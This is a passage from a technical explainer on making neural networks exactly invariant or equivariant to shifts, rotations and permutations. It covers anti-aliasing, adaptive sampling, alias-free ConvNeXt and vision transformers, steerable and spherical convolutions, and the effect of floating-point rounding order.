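The networks had trained on randomly placed crops, so they had learned some invariance, but it depended on how familiar the image was. With the crop protocol, predictions almost never changed for images that closely resembled training images, but they changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images, such as a dog photographed from far away among other objects. Classifiers that used features from early layers changed their answer less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose in deeper layers, after more subsampling and nonlinearities.

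Larger models and more data have not removed the problem seen in these older networks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested models including DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, which was trained on about two billion captioned images. A one-pixel shift could significantly change the models' internal descriptions of about 40% of test images.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang blurs the feature map before subsampling it, a standard technique in signal processing. With weights of ¼, ½ and ¼, the blur turns 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 into 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. The layer then keeps 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 from the original signal and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 from the shifted one. These are much closer than before, and both add up to 3. The totals match because this blur completely removes the +1, −1 wave, which makes A zero for any input.

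Consistency is how often a network gives the same class to two shifted versions of an image. On ImageNet, Zhang's widest blur raised the consistency of ResNet50 from 89.20% to 91.31%. Accuracy also rose, from 76.16% to 77.04%, although blurring discards information. Doubling the number of layers instead raised consistency by only 0.6 points.

The gains were larger on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. In a network trained without shifted copies, a wide blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1% and added about 12% to the running time. Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. In a network trained on shifted copies with a blur five pixels wide, accuracy held steady but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. The training loss does not measure consistency, so minimizing it need not preserve the blur.

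Azulay and Weiss tested the blurred ImageNet networks with their own protocols and found that a one-pixel shift could still change about 15% of predictions for small images on a black background. They attribute this to the nonlinearities. In the example above, suppose the next layer subtracts 0.8 and applies ReLU. The values 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 become 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2, but the four values of 0.75 all become 0. The two totals were equal after the blur but are now 0.4 and 0.

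Even an ideal blur filter, which removes every frequency above the limit and leaves the rest untouched, cannot prevent this. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, one version of the filtered signal has a peak of 1 after subsampling, while the shifted version never exceeds about 0.64. A ReLU with a threshold between those values keeps the first peak but sets the entire second signal to zero.

### Choosing the sampling grid from the data

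A one-pixel shift moves the values from one sampling grid to the other, but a conventional layer always keeps the same grid. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, instead use a layer that sums the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest sum. In the unblurred example, the two grids hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, with sums of squares of 2 and 4, so the layer keeps 1, 1, 1, 1 whether or not the signal has shifted. An image has four possible grids for a stride of two, and s² for a stride of s.

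The kept values are then the same for both versions, though their positions may be shifted. ReLU therefore has the same effect on both, and averaging at the end gives identical outputs. This is canonicalization applied inside the network. Aliasing still distorts the feature map, but the distortion no longer depends on the shift.

On ImageNet, this adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.39% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.88% to 67.05%, with no shifted images in training. On CIFAR-10, consistency was 100% even before training. The accuracy gain is less certain, because on CIFAR-10 it largely disappeared when both kinds of network trained on shifted copies.

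Chaman and Dokmanić also tested consistency on photographs turned upside down, which the networks had not encountered in training:

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Consistency, upright | Consistency, upside down |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on shifted copies | 97.84% | 84.94% |
| Blur five pixels wide | 98.19% | 89.21% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 100% |

Only the exact method stayed consistent on unfamiliar images. All of these networks had between 44% and 48% accuracy on the upside-down photographs, because the guarantee covers shifts but not flips.

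Like other canonicalizations, the method can fail when there is a tie. In two versions that combined it with blurring, 2 and 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images had grids with equal sums, which reduced consistency to 99.996% and 99.98%. Feature maps with an odd width reduced consistency more, to 98.13% in one test, because a circular shift then no longer exchanges the grids cleanly.

Other rules can replace the sum of squares. In *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022), the network learns the rule. For tasks such as labelling every pixel, the output must also move by the right amount when the input shifts. *Truly shift-equivariant convolutional neural networks with adaptive polyphase upsampling* (2021) points out that adaptive sampling alone does not ensure this, because how far the output shifts depends on which grid the layer chose.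 Both papers add a matching upsampling layer to correct the shift.

Adaptive sampling handles only whole-pixel shifts, which move the existing values without changing them. A half-pixel shift produces new values on every grid, so the layer has no identical copy to select.

### Why ReLU and GELU create unlimited frequencies

Michaeli and colleagues define a fractional shift by treating the pixels as samples of a smooth signal with no frequencies above the grid's limit. Exactly one such signal passes through the pixel values. A half-pixel shift moves this signal by half a pixel and samples it again. A network is equivariant to such shifts if each layer acts on the samples as some shift-equivariant operation would act on the smooth signal. Convolution and subsampling after an ideal filter do this, but most nonlinearities do not.

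A single wave, cos x, shows why. Squaring it gives

cos² x = ½ + ½ cos 2x,

so the highest frequency doubles and nothing lies above it. In general, a polynomial of degree d multiplies the highest frequency by at most d. ReLU cuts off the negative half of the wave and leaves a sharp corner, which takes infinitely many frequencies to reproduce:

ReLU(cos x) = 0.318 + 0.5 cos x + 0.212 cos 2x − 0.042 cos 4x + 0.018 cos 6x − …

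GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many recent networks use, has no corner, so it produces weaker high frequencies than ReLU. But as with ReLU, the frequencies it produces from cos x have no upper limit. Every wave cos kx is a polynomial in cos x (for example, cos 2x = 2cos² x − 1), so a nonlinearity that turned cos x into a finite sum of such waves would have to be a polynomial over the range from −1 to 1, and neither ReLU nor GELU is a polynomial there.

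Applying a polynomial directly to coarse samples can break translation invariance. Chaman and Dokmanić state a theorem that, after ideal filtering and subsampling by two, the sum of any whole power of the values stays the same when the input shifts. This is true for squares but false for cubes. The wave cos(πn/3) repeats every six pixels, so it can be sampled at every second pixel without aliasing. The even pixels hold 1, −½, −½ and the odd pixels hold ½, −1, ½. The squares add up to 1.5 on both grids, but the cubes add up to 0.75 on the even grid and −0.75 on the odd one.

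Michaeli and colleagues avoid this by making room for the new frequencies. For a polynomial of degree d, their layer works in four steps:

1. Upsample the feature map by a factor of (d + 1)/2, using ideal interpolation.
2. Apply the polynomial to each value.
3. Remove all frequencies above the original grid's limit.
4. Return to the original grid.

For d = 2, with the original grid's highest frequency set to 1, squaring produces frequencies up to 2, while the finer grid can hold frequencies up to 1.5. Frequencies between 1.5 and 2 fold back to between 1 and 1.5. Step 3 removes everything above 1, so the aliasing never reaches the frequencies the layer keeps. No finite upsampling factor could achieve this for ReLU or GELU.

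### An exact network on ImageNet

Michaeli and colleagues applied the method to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They replaced GELU with polynomials of degree 2 and filtered the feature maps before each subsampling step. They also had to change the normalization, because the original layer divides each pixel by a different number, which is another nonlinearity. The new version divides the whole feature map by one number.

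The table compares the result with the original network and with adaptive sampling. In the worst-case tests, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly at every shift in a set. The shifts in the last row are fractions of a pixel with denominators up to 12.

| ImageNet result | Original ConvNeXt | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unshifted images | 82.12% | 82.11% | 81.04% |
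| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 94.816% | 99.998% | 100% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 92.034% | 93.227% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy, whole pixels | 76.63% | 82.11% | 81.04% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 73.65% | 79.68% | 81.04% |
| Worst-case accuracy, finer fractions | 77.82% | 76.31% | 81.04% |

The alias-free network's accuracy is the same in every test, as the orbit-error theorem requires. If only whole-pixel shifts occur, adaptive sampling is the better choice, because it has the same guarantee and is about one point more accurate. For shifts by the finer fractions of a pixel, however, adaptive sampling did slightly worse than the original network.

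The researchers made their changes one at a time. Consistency was about 97% until the last change, which added upsampling around the polynomials and raised it to 100%. Together, the changes lowered accuracy by 1.08 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to the new normalization. Training took 418 hours instead of 84 on the same eight processors, and classifying an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39.

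They also applied fractional shifts to ImageNet images corrupted by noise, blur, simulated weather and similar damage. The relative loss of accuracy from shifting grew from 5% to as much as 23% as the corruption became more severe. According to the figure caption, this growing loss occurred in the original and adaptive-sampling networks, and the alias-free network was unaffected. One sentence in the paper mistakenly attributes the loss to the alias-free network, but the caption is consistent with the proof, which holds for corrupted images as well as clean ones.

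### The conditions of the proof

The alias-free guarantee covers circular shifts with ideal interpolation. In a circular shift, pixels that leave one side of the image return on the other. This is unrealistic for most photographs, but it matches what happens when an object moves across a uniform background, as in many medical images, or when a panoramic camera turns horizontally. If part of the scene leaves the frame as the camera moves, the input loses information and the guarantee no longer applies.

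Ideal interpolation requires an image with no frequencies above the pixel grid's limit. Michaeli and colleagues argue that camera optics nearly meet this condition, because a lens opening removes all detail finer than a certain size and designers match the sensor to that size. But the camera's software then applies nonlinear processing, which can break the condition before the image reaches the network.

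Outside these conditions, the alias-free network was more robust than the others but not invariant. With ordinary bilinear interpolation, its worst-case accuracy was more than 4 points higher than the other networks' in the largest test. When the researchers moved the crop by up to ten pixels, it led the original network by 2.9 points and adaptive sampling by 2 points.

Shifman and Weiss found that, 11% of the time, realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool models built to be robust to circular shifts. Their remedy, a form of canonicalization, brings the rate for leading models below 5% but lowers accuracy by about one point.

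### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. This is the same as a convolution with a stride equal to the patch width, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Many transformers also add a code for each patch's absolute position, which directly breaks translation symmetry.

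Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, replace the single large stride with a short convolutional network that reduces the resolution in stages, with a filter at each stage. A single filter suited to a stride of 16 would have removed most of the fine detail. They also remove the position codes, a change that slightly improved accuracy when they tested it alone.

Attention, the operation that combines information from different patches, needs a change too. It computes three matrices from the tokens, known as queries Q, keys K and values V, with one row for each patch and one column for each feature. Standard attention applies a nonlinearity, softmax, to a table that compares every patch with every other. A one-pixel shift of the image is only a sixteenth of a patch, and softmax is not equivariant to such fractional shifts. Michaeli and Soudry use attention of the form

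Q f(KᵀV),

where f can be any function of a matrix. Each entry of KᵀV multiplies one key feature by one value feature at every patch and adds up the products. A shift moves both features together, so the sum stays the same, even for fractional shifts if the features contain no aliasing. The output is then a weighted sum of query features, which move with the image, and the weights do not change. A closely related form was already in use in XCiT, the transformer that they modified.

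| XCiT-Small on ImageNet | Original | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unshifted images | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | 91.4% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Consistency, half-pixel shifts | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Worst-case accuracy, half-pixel steps | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |

The alias-free transformer is not exactly invariant because it keeps GELU, which causes aliasing that upsampling reduces but cannot remove. Replacing GELU with polynomials would make the network exactly invariant, apart from rounding, but in a smaller version this lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The same substitution reduced the convolutional network's accuracy far less. Michaeli and Soudry suggest that polynomials may limit what the short network at the transformer's input can represent, since most of the accuracy loss disappeared when they kept GELU there.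 Training the alias-free XCiT-Small took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the original.

The exact theorem therefore does not cover this transformer. In tests with moved crops and bilinear shifts, it was still more robust than the original XCiT, the adaptive-sampling version and three other vision transformers.

*Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages a trained model's predictions over several positions of the patch grid. This requires no retraining, but the model must run once for each position. By the argument for group averaging, the averaged prediction would be exactly invariant to whole-pixel circular shifts if the average covered all 256 positions of a grid of 16×16-pixel patches and the model was already invariant to shifts by whole patches. A transformer with absolute position codes does not meet the second condition.

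## Keeping rotation invariance on grids and spheres

A whole-pixel shift moves a square pixel grid onto itself, but the only rotations that do so are multiples of 90 degrees. Neighbouring pixels are one unit apart and rotation preserves distance, so such a rotation must turn the step between two neighbours into another one-unit step along the grid, and only four of those exist. On an n × n image with pixels numbered from zero, a quarter-turn moves the value at (x, y) to (y, n − 1 − x).

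Other regular grids add few exact rotations. In a grid's own coordinates, a rotation that maps the grid onto itself is a matrix of whole numbers, so its diagonal entries sum to a whole number. For a rotation by θ, that sum is 2 cos θ in any coordinates, so θ must be a multiple of 60 or 90 degrees. Luu and colleagues name hexagonal and polar grids as ways to get exact 45-degree turns, but a hexagonal grid allows only multiples of 60 degrees. A polar grid, whose pixels lie on rings and spokes, could provide 45-degree turns but would lose exact shifts.

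Rotating an image on a square grid by 45 degrees puts most pixels between grid positions, so software has to interpolate. Bilinear interpolation, a common method, gives each new pixel a weighted average of the four old pixels nearest to the point it came from. Suppose one pixel next to the centre of rotation has a brightness of 1 and all the others are 0. A single quarter-turn moves the 1 intact to its new position, but two 45-degree turns with bilinear interpolation leave only 0.38 there and spread some of the rest over neighbouring pixels. Interpolated turns therefore break the rule that two transformations in succession must equal their combination, and the equivariance proofs rely on that rule. *REViT* (2026), a paper on rotation-equivariant vision transformers, attributes the errors of networks with 8 and 12 orientations, which are equivariant in theory, to this interpolation.

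### The size condition

Restricting a network to quarter-turns doesn't make it exact if it subsamples. A layer with kernel size k and stride s reads a window k pixels wide, moves s pixels along, and repeats until the next window would not fit. On a feature map i pixels wide, output position x reads the pixels from sx to sx + k − 1. Mirroring the map sends pixel j to i − 1 − j, so this window becomes the pixels from i − k − sx to i − 1 − sx. An equivariant layer needs a window in exactly that place. Windows start only at multiples of s, so i − k − sx must be a multiple of s, which means that

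(i − k) mod s = 0.

A quarter-turn swaps the two coordinates and reverses one of them, so the same condition applies. Edixhoven, Lengyel and van Gemert (2023) proved the condition for quarter-turns and reflections in *Using and Abusing Equivariance*. It must hold in every layer, and i must include any padding.

With a kernel size of 3 and a stride of 2, the windows on a map 33 pixels wide start at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 30, and the last window ends at pixel 32, the edge of the map. Their centres are the odd pixels from 1 to 31. Mirroring the map exchanges 1 with 31 and 3 with 29, so the layer uses the same windows as before. On a map 32 pixels wide, the last window ends at pixel 30 and pixel 31 is left over. The centres are the odd pixels from 1 to 29, but after mirroring they fall on the pixels that were originally 30, 28 and so on down to 2, so the layer samples the even pixels,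 just as it would after a one-pixel shift.

One failing layer breaks the symmetry of the whole network. The table follows a small digit classifier from the paper through its layers, assuming it uses no padding.

| Layer | Kernel, stride | 28-pixel input | Remainder | 29-pixel input | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutions 1 and 2 | 3, 1 | 28 → 26 → 24 | 0 | 29 → 27 → 25 | 0 |
| Max pooling | 2, 2 | 24 → 12 | 0 | 25 → 12 | 1 |
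| Convolutions 3 to 6 | 3, 1 | 12 → 10 → 8 → 6 → 4 | 0 | 12 → 10 → 8 → 6 → 4 | 0 |
| Convolution 7 | 4, 1 | 4 → 1 | 0 | 4 → 1 | 0 |

Layers with a stride of 1 always pass. The pooling layer passes at 28 pixels but fails at 27 and 29.

A standard ResNet-18 fails the same check at its usual input size of 224 pixels. Its first layer has a kernel size of 7, a stride of 2 and three pixels of padding on each side, so i − k is 230 − 7 = 223, which is odd. At 225 pixels, every layer passes. With a stride of 2, odd kernels need an odd size and even kernels need an even one, so the 2×2 pooling in Luu and colleagues' network stays exact on even sizes.

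Hölzl and colleagues built a network that is exactly invariant to 90-degree rotations from ConvNeXt, whose subsampling windows tile a 224-pixel image without gaps or overlaps. They divide the usual number of channels among the four orientations instead of multiplying it by four. Each block applies one 7×7 spatial filter in four rotated copies, then mixes the orientations with weights that depend only on the angle between the input and output orientations. The standard ConvNeXt has six times as many parameters and needs 1.6 times as many operations.

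Two other mistakes can make a model inexact under quarter-turns even if every size is right. Luu and colleagues show that rotating a group convolution's filter offsets in the wrong direction leaves half-turns exact but causes errors about as large as the signal at 90 and 270 degrees. Testing only half-turns would miss this. The second mistake is to give neurons individual settings. In Luu and colleagues' network of spiking neurons, which accumulate input over time and fire at a threshold, letting these settings vary by 1% between orientations caused an equivariance error of about 20% after three blocks.

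### Training when the size condition fails

Edixhoven and colleagues first tested whether a network could learn to tell one image from its own quarter-turned copy when the size condition fails, a task that is impossible for an invariant network. Their tiny network had one group convolution with a stride of 2, an average over all positions, a maximum over the four orientations and a linear classifier. With a 32-pixel image, it separated the two copies perfectly, because training had found a filter whose responses to them were almost opposite. The same architecture could not separate them when the image was 33 pixels wide.

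They then trained a ResNet-18 with built-in quarter-turn symmetry to classify ImageNet photographs at 224 pixels, a task that did not require it to recognise orientation. The equivariance error at first fell in every stage of the network. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 30, the error in the last stage rose quickly and settled above its value before training. The researchers conclude that the network learned to be less equivariant, but they did not divide the error by the size of the features, so part of the rise could come from the features growing larger.

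The same test on PatchCamelyon, a set of microscope images of tissue with no natural orientation, is harder to interpret. The last stage's error increased throughout training according to the figure caption, but gradually decreased according to the main text.

The effect on accuracy is clearer. The researchers compared a standard network, an equivariant network whose input size failed the size condition (approximate), and one whose input size met it in every layer (exact). They added no rotations to the training data. The "turned" columns give the average accuracy over all four quarter-turns of the test images.

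| Dataset | Standard, original | Approximate, original | Exact, original | Standard, turned | Approximate, turned | Exact, turned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 | 82.18% | 86.28% | 86.65% | 68.78% | 83.32% | 86.65% |
| PatchCamelyon | 85.35% | 87.52% | 87.40% | 82.43% | 86.66% | 87.40% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.20% | 94.80% | 93.41% | 52.68% | 79.19% | 93.41% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.09% | 75.00% | 72.28% | 38.62% | 58.82% | 72.28% |
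| ImageNet | 70.00% | 72.48% | 72.55% | 48.10% | 60.01% | 72.55% |

The exact network has the same accuracy in both settings on every dataset, as the orbit-error theorem implies. The turned averages include the upright images, so they understate how much accuracy the other networks lose when images are turned. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the three turned orientations alone was about 74% for the approximate network and about 39% for the standard network. The approximate and exact networks differed little in accuracy on flowers and tissue, which already appear at many angles in the training data.

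The accuracy lost to exact invariance varied by dataset. The approximate network was 1.39 points better than the exact one on upright CIFAR-10 images and 2.72 points better on CIFAR-100, but there was almost no difference on ImageNet in the single run reported. On upright handwritten digits, averaged over 100 runs, the exact network reached 97.69% and the two approximate ones 98.42% and 98.52%. When all three trained on rotated digits, the approximate networks learned the symmetry from the data, and the three networks' accuracies on rotated digits were within 0.05 points of each other.

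A network that handles quarter-turns exactly also does better at the angles in between. Bilinear interpolation treats all four sides of a pixel alike, so rotating a digit by 135 degrees gives the same image as rotating it by 45 degrees and then making a quarter-turn. An exact network therefore has the same error at both angles, and training it on any 90-degree range of angles covers the whole circle. In one experiment, the training digits were rotated by angles centred on 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 or 40 degrees. The exact network became almost invariant to all rotations, while the other networks lost accuracy at the angles missing from training.

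Edixhoven and colleagues also found that padding strongly affected how well their networks handled unseen rotations, and they could not explain why.

### Steerable filters

A network that needs more than four orientations has to rotate its filters by angles that don't fit the grid. Interpolating the filter's values would blur them. A steerable filter avoids this because it is a formula that can be rotated exactly. The formula adds up terms that each multiply a function of the distance r from the centre by a wave around the centre, such as cos ℓφ or sin ℓφ, where φ is the angle and ℓ is a whole number. Training sets only the coefficients. Rotating a wave by θ gives

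cos ℓ(φ − θ) = cos ℓθ cos ℓφ + sin ℓθ sin ℓφ,

which is a weighted sum of the two original waves. For ℓ = 1, for example, cos φ responds to vertical edges and sin φ to horizontal ones. Rotating the first by 30 degrees gives 0.866 cos φ + 0.5 sin φ.

The rotation is exact for the formula, but the network multiplies pixels by the formula's values at only a few grid points. In a 3×3 filter, the four side pixels are at distance 1 from the centre and the four corner pixels at distance 1.41. The wave cos 2φ is 1, −1, 1, −1 on the sides and zero at the corners. After a 45-degree turn, it is zero on the sides, and the 1s and −1s are at the corners, where the distance function has a different value. If that function is a bell curve centred on distance 1 with a width of 0.6 pixels, the width that Luu and colleagues use, the corner values are 0.79 times the original side values, so the turn also changes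 the size of the filter's weights. Waves with a higher ℓ can also be aliased.

Luu and colleagues measured the relative equivariance error of two such layers before training, comparing steerable filters with bilinear interpolation of an ordinary filter:

| Orientations | Bilinear filter | Steerable filter |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| 8 | 0.242 | 0.160 |
| 16 | 0.379 | 0.192 |

Rotating the test inputs contributed only 0.006 to 0.008 to the error, so nearly all of the error at 8 and 16 orientations came from the layers. The error also grew with depth, rising from 0.037 after the first block to 0.32 after the third in a separate test of the spiking network with eight orientations.

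These errors greatly affect accuracy. The next table gives the average accuracy over eight rotations spaced 45 degrees apart, for an ordinary convolutional network and a non-spiking equivariant network with eight orientations.

| Network and training images | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, upright | 41.02% | 25.79% | 24.05% | 38.96% | 25.23% |
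| Ordinary, rotated | 95.74% | 83.26% | 72.86% | 67.51% | 39.15% |
| Eight orientations, upright | 87.88% | 59.31% | 56.12% | 64.92% | 38.40% |
| Eight orientations, rotated | 98.30% | 90.56% | 92.12% | 78.37% | 46.32% |

On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the equivariant network trained without rotated images did worse than an ordinary network trained with them, though some of these differences are within the uncertainty between runs. For quarter-turns alone, the exact network had matched or beaten an ordinary network trained with augmentation.

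The averages also don't show at which angles accuracy fell. Four of the eight turns are quarter-turns, which the filters still handle exactly. If the network scored about 91% on those Fashion-MNIST images, as the four-orientation version did, its accuracy at the other four angles was only about 27%. The eight-orientation network therefore needs training on rotated images, and with that training it gave the best result on every dataset.

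The problem extends beyond small classifiers. *S³E-Det* (2026) describes an object detector that is exact for quarter-turns on suitable grids. At angles that required interpolation, the discrepancy in its raw outputs was 0.35, although the mean interpolation residual was only 0.014.

### How the error falls with resolution

Kundu and Kondor (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Steerable Convolutions*, derived an upper bound for layers that resample the patch around each pixel at n evenly spaced angles. For a rotation R combined with a shift t, the equivariance error is at most

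C × (Δ(t, R) + Δ(R) + n^(−α)) × (total size of the feature map).

C is a constant that depends on the filter and the interpolation method. The Δ terms measure how much interpolating an already interpolated image differs from interpolating the original once. They are zero when the transformation maps the pixel grid onto itself, as quarter-turns and whole-pixel shifts do. The last term comes from using a limited number of angles, and α depends on how smoothly the interpolation varies. For linear interpolation α is 1, so doubling the number of angles halves this term. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel, so its output jumps from one value to the next. In that case α is 0, and using more angles doesn't improve the bound.

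Adding angles reduces only the last term. At 45 degrees the Δ terms remain, because they depend on the image grid. For quarter-turns of a flat image, the layer is exact if the angles also map onto each other, which requires n to be a multiple of 4. In three dimensions, a cubic grid maps onto itself under a quarter-turn about any of its three axes, but Kundu and Kondor's angular grid of latitude and longitude lines maps onto itself only under turns about the vertical axis. A quarter-turn about either of the other axes therefore causes an error even though the image needs no interpolation.

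In *Image-to-Image Translation Framework Embedded with Rotation Symmetry Priors*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) bound the error of a whole ReLU network. If the symmetry in the data is a true rotation, the bound is Ch², where h is the distance between neighbouring pixels, so halving h would cut the bound to a quarter. C depends on how sharply the image and the filters vary, and it contains a product over all layers, so it can be very large in a deep network.

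The h² rule also assumes that the filters stay equally smooth as the pixels shrink. On a finer grid, a 3×3 filter with the same weights covers a smaller area, so it varies more sharply. Its second derivative grows in proportion to 1/h², which cancels the h² in that part of the bound. The filters would have to cover more pixels to benefit from a higher resolution.

### Exact layers on a sphere

Maps of the sky or of the Earth's weather cover a sphere, where rotations take the place of shifts. No fine grid on a sphere maps onto itself under many different rotations. Apart from groups built around a single axis, the largest finite rotation group is that of the icosahedron, which has 60 rotations. A spherical layer therefore can't handle all rotations exactly by rearranging pixels.

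*Learning without relearning physical symmetry* (Williamson, Jeffrey and Whiteway, 2026) uses integrals instead. A convolution that integrates over the entire sphere is equivariant to every rotation, because rotating the sphere doesn't change the value of an integral. A computer has to replace the integral with a weighted sum over pixels, called a quadrature. For band-limited functions, which have no waves above a certain frequency, the sum can equal the integral exactly.

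On a circle, for example, the square of the wave cos γ averages ½ over all angles γ. Three equally spaced samples, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, have the values 1, ¼ and ¼, which also average ½. Rotating the wave changes the three values but not their average. Two samples, at 0 and 180 degrees, average 1, but they average 0 after the wave rotates by 90 degrees. Squaring doubles the wave's frequency from 1 to 2, so keeping the average constant under rotation takes more than 2 equally spaced samples.

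The layer of Williamson and colleagues stores a value for each position and orientation, and it multiplies a feature map by a filter before summing. Multiplying two waves adds their frequencies, which leads to two conditions:

1. If the features and the filter contain orientation frequencies up to N, the number of orientation samples must exceed 2N.
2. Let L_f and L_ψ be the highest frequencies of the features and the filter across the sphere. The pixel weights must integrate every function exactly up to a frequency L_w that is at least L_f + L_ψ.

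The frequencies in the second condition are degrees of spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves. The network uses HEALPix, a standard division of the sky into pixels of equal area. Equal weights satisfy the integration requirement only approximately, so the researchers solve for weights that satisfy it with residuals of about 10⁻¹⁵.

Orientations also need a reference direction, and the natural choice, local north, varies across the sphere. When the sphere rotates, each feature gains a phase that depends on how far local north has turned at its position. The filter's angles shift by the same amount, so these phases cancel in the sum, and each output gains only the phase for its own position.

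When both conditions hold, the convolution is exactly equivariant to all rotations, but the second condition is hard to meet. The network's filters are zero beyond a small distance from their centre, and a nonzero band-limited function cannot be zero over a whole region of the sphere, so the filters cannot be strictly band-limited. The researchers treat them as band-limited at an "effective" frequency, which makes the equivariance approximate even before the nonlinearities. In one of their test tasks, the input maps alone contain frequencies up to L_w, which leaves no bandwidth for the filter.

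### The error that remains

On a sphere, as on a flat grid, nonlinearities such as ReLU create frequencies with no upper limit. Williamson and colleagues consider this the likely cause of the remaining error in their trained networks. Reducing the number of orientation samples increased the error, as expected. They measured the error by randomly rotating maps of weak gravitational lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by matter between them and us, and recording how much the predicted cosmological quantities changed. In the table, the prediction error is for those quantities, and the denoising error is for removing noise and other contamination from maps of the cosmic microwave background.

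| Network | Change under rotation | Prediction error | Denoising error | Time for first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on a flat projection | 107.22% | 0.0486 | 0.749 | 0.71 ms |
| DISCO, filters without a direction | 2.36% | 0.0262 | 0.421 | 1.93 ms |
| DeepSphere, pixels as a graph | 71.56% | 0.0229 | 0.176 | 54.86 ms |
| Williamson and colleagues | 1.39% | 0.0165 | 0.226 | 27.91 ms |

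Adding a band limit to the network reduced its error under rotation to 10⁻⁴, which supports the explanation that high frequencies cause most of the error.

DISCO changed far less under rotation than DeepSphere but predicted the cosmological quantities less accurately, perhaps because its filters respond equally in all directions and cannot represent oriented features. DeepSphere was the most accurate at denoising, where the telescope's noise has a preferred orientation, so the task does not have full rotational symmetry.

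Spherical networks have a counterpart to replacing GELU with a polynomial. Kundu and Kondor describe earlier networks that apply the nonlinearity directly to the frequency coefficients, using Clebsch–Gordan products. These products at most double the highest frequency, so the network can compute the result without sampling it on a grid. According to Williamson and colleagues, such networks are exactly equivariant but require a lot of computation.

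## Rounding error and numerical precision

The proofs of exact invariance assume real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. Even a model that is exactly invariant in theory is therefore slightly inexact when it runs. The errors are usually tiny, but the number formats that run fastest on current hardware round thousands of times more coarsely than the standard 32-bit format.

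### Why the order of a sum matters

A floating-point number works like scientific notation in base two. The mantissa holds the significant digits and the exponent sets the scale. BF16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning, stores 7 mantissa bits after an implied leading 1, so its numbers have 8 significant bits. Between 256 and 512, BF16 can represent only even whole numbers.

Suppose a program adds 256, 1 and 1 in BF16 and rounds after each step. The first sum, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for such cases rounds it to 256. Adding the second 1 gives 256 again. If the program adds the two 1s first, it gets 2 and then 258, which needs no rounding:

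(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but (1 + 1) + 256 = 258.

The same thing happens in FP32, the standard 32-bit format, when the large number is 16,777,216.

Sum pooling adds up the features of a set's items, usually in the order in which they arrive. Rounding can make the total depend on that order, so sum pooling is permutation invariant only up to rounding error. In bfloat16, for example, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so adding 256, 1 and 1 in that order gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. With two items, sum pooling is exactly invariant, because a + b and b + a round to the same number. Max pooling is exactly invariant for any number of items, because picking the largest value requires no rounding.

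When a program adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. If large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel, the error can be a large fraction of the total. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) found that reordering 100 random numbers in FP64, the 64-bit format, changed their total by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and reordering a million changed it by 2 to 4 × 10⁻¹³. Some tests of the chemistry program CP2K allow errors of only 10⁻¹⁴.

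### Graph networks on GPUs

On a graphics processor (GPU), the order of addition can vary between runs on the same input. Thousands of threads run at once, and when several of them add to the same total, the usual "atomic" addition adds their contributions in whatever order they finish. Graph networks rely heavily on such sums, because each node adds up messages from its neighbours.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small graph network, GraphSAGE, to classify 2,708 scientific papers by topic from their text and citations. They trained it 1,000 times from the same starting point, and the order of addition in one operation was the only thing that could vary. All 1,000 networks ended with different weights, though their losses were similar. The researchers also measured how much the outputs varied:

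| Training | Use | Outputs that differed | Average relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Fixed order | 0% | 0 |
| Fixed order | Varying order | 12% | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Varying order | Fixed order | 16% | 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Varying order | Varying order | 21% | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

Only the second row isolates rounding in a finished model. In the last two rows, the networks being compared also have different weights.

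### Making the sum independent of order

The simplest remedy is to make the program always add in the same order. For a plain sum of about four million numbers, the fastest fixed-order method was 0.2% slower than the fastest varying-order one on one NVIDIA GPU and 4.5% slower on another, and on an AMD GPU a fixed-order method was the fastest. The slowdown was larger in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Its operation for adding values at listed positions took 161 microseconds in a fixed order and 12.8 in a varying one. With a fixed order, training GraphSAGE took 0.48 seconds instead of 0.18, and running it took 3.92 milliseconds instead of 2.17.

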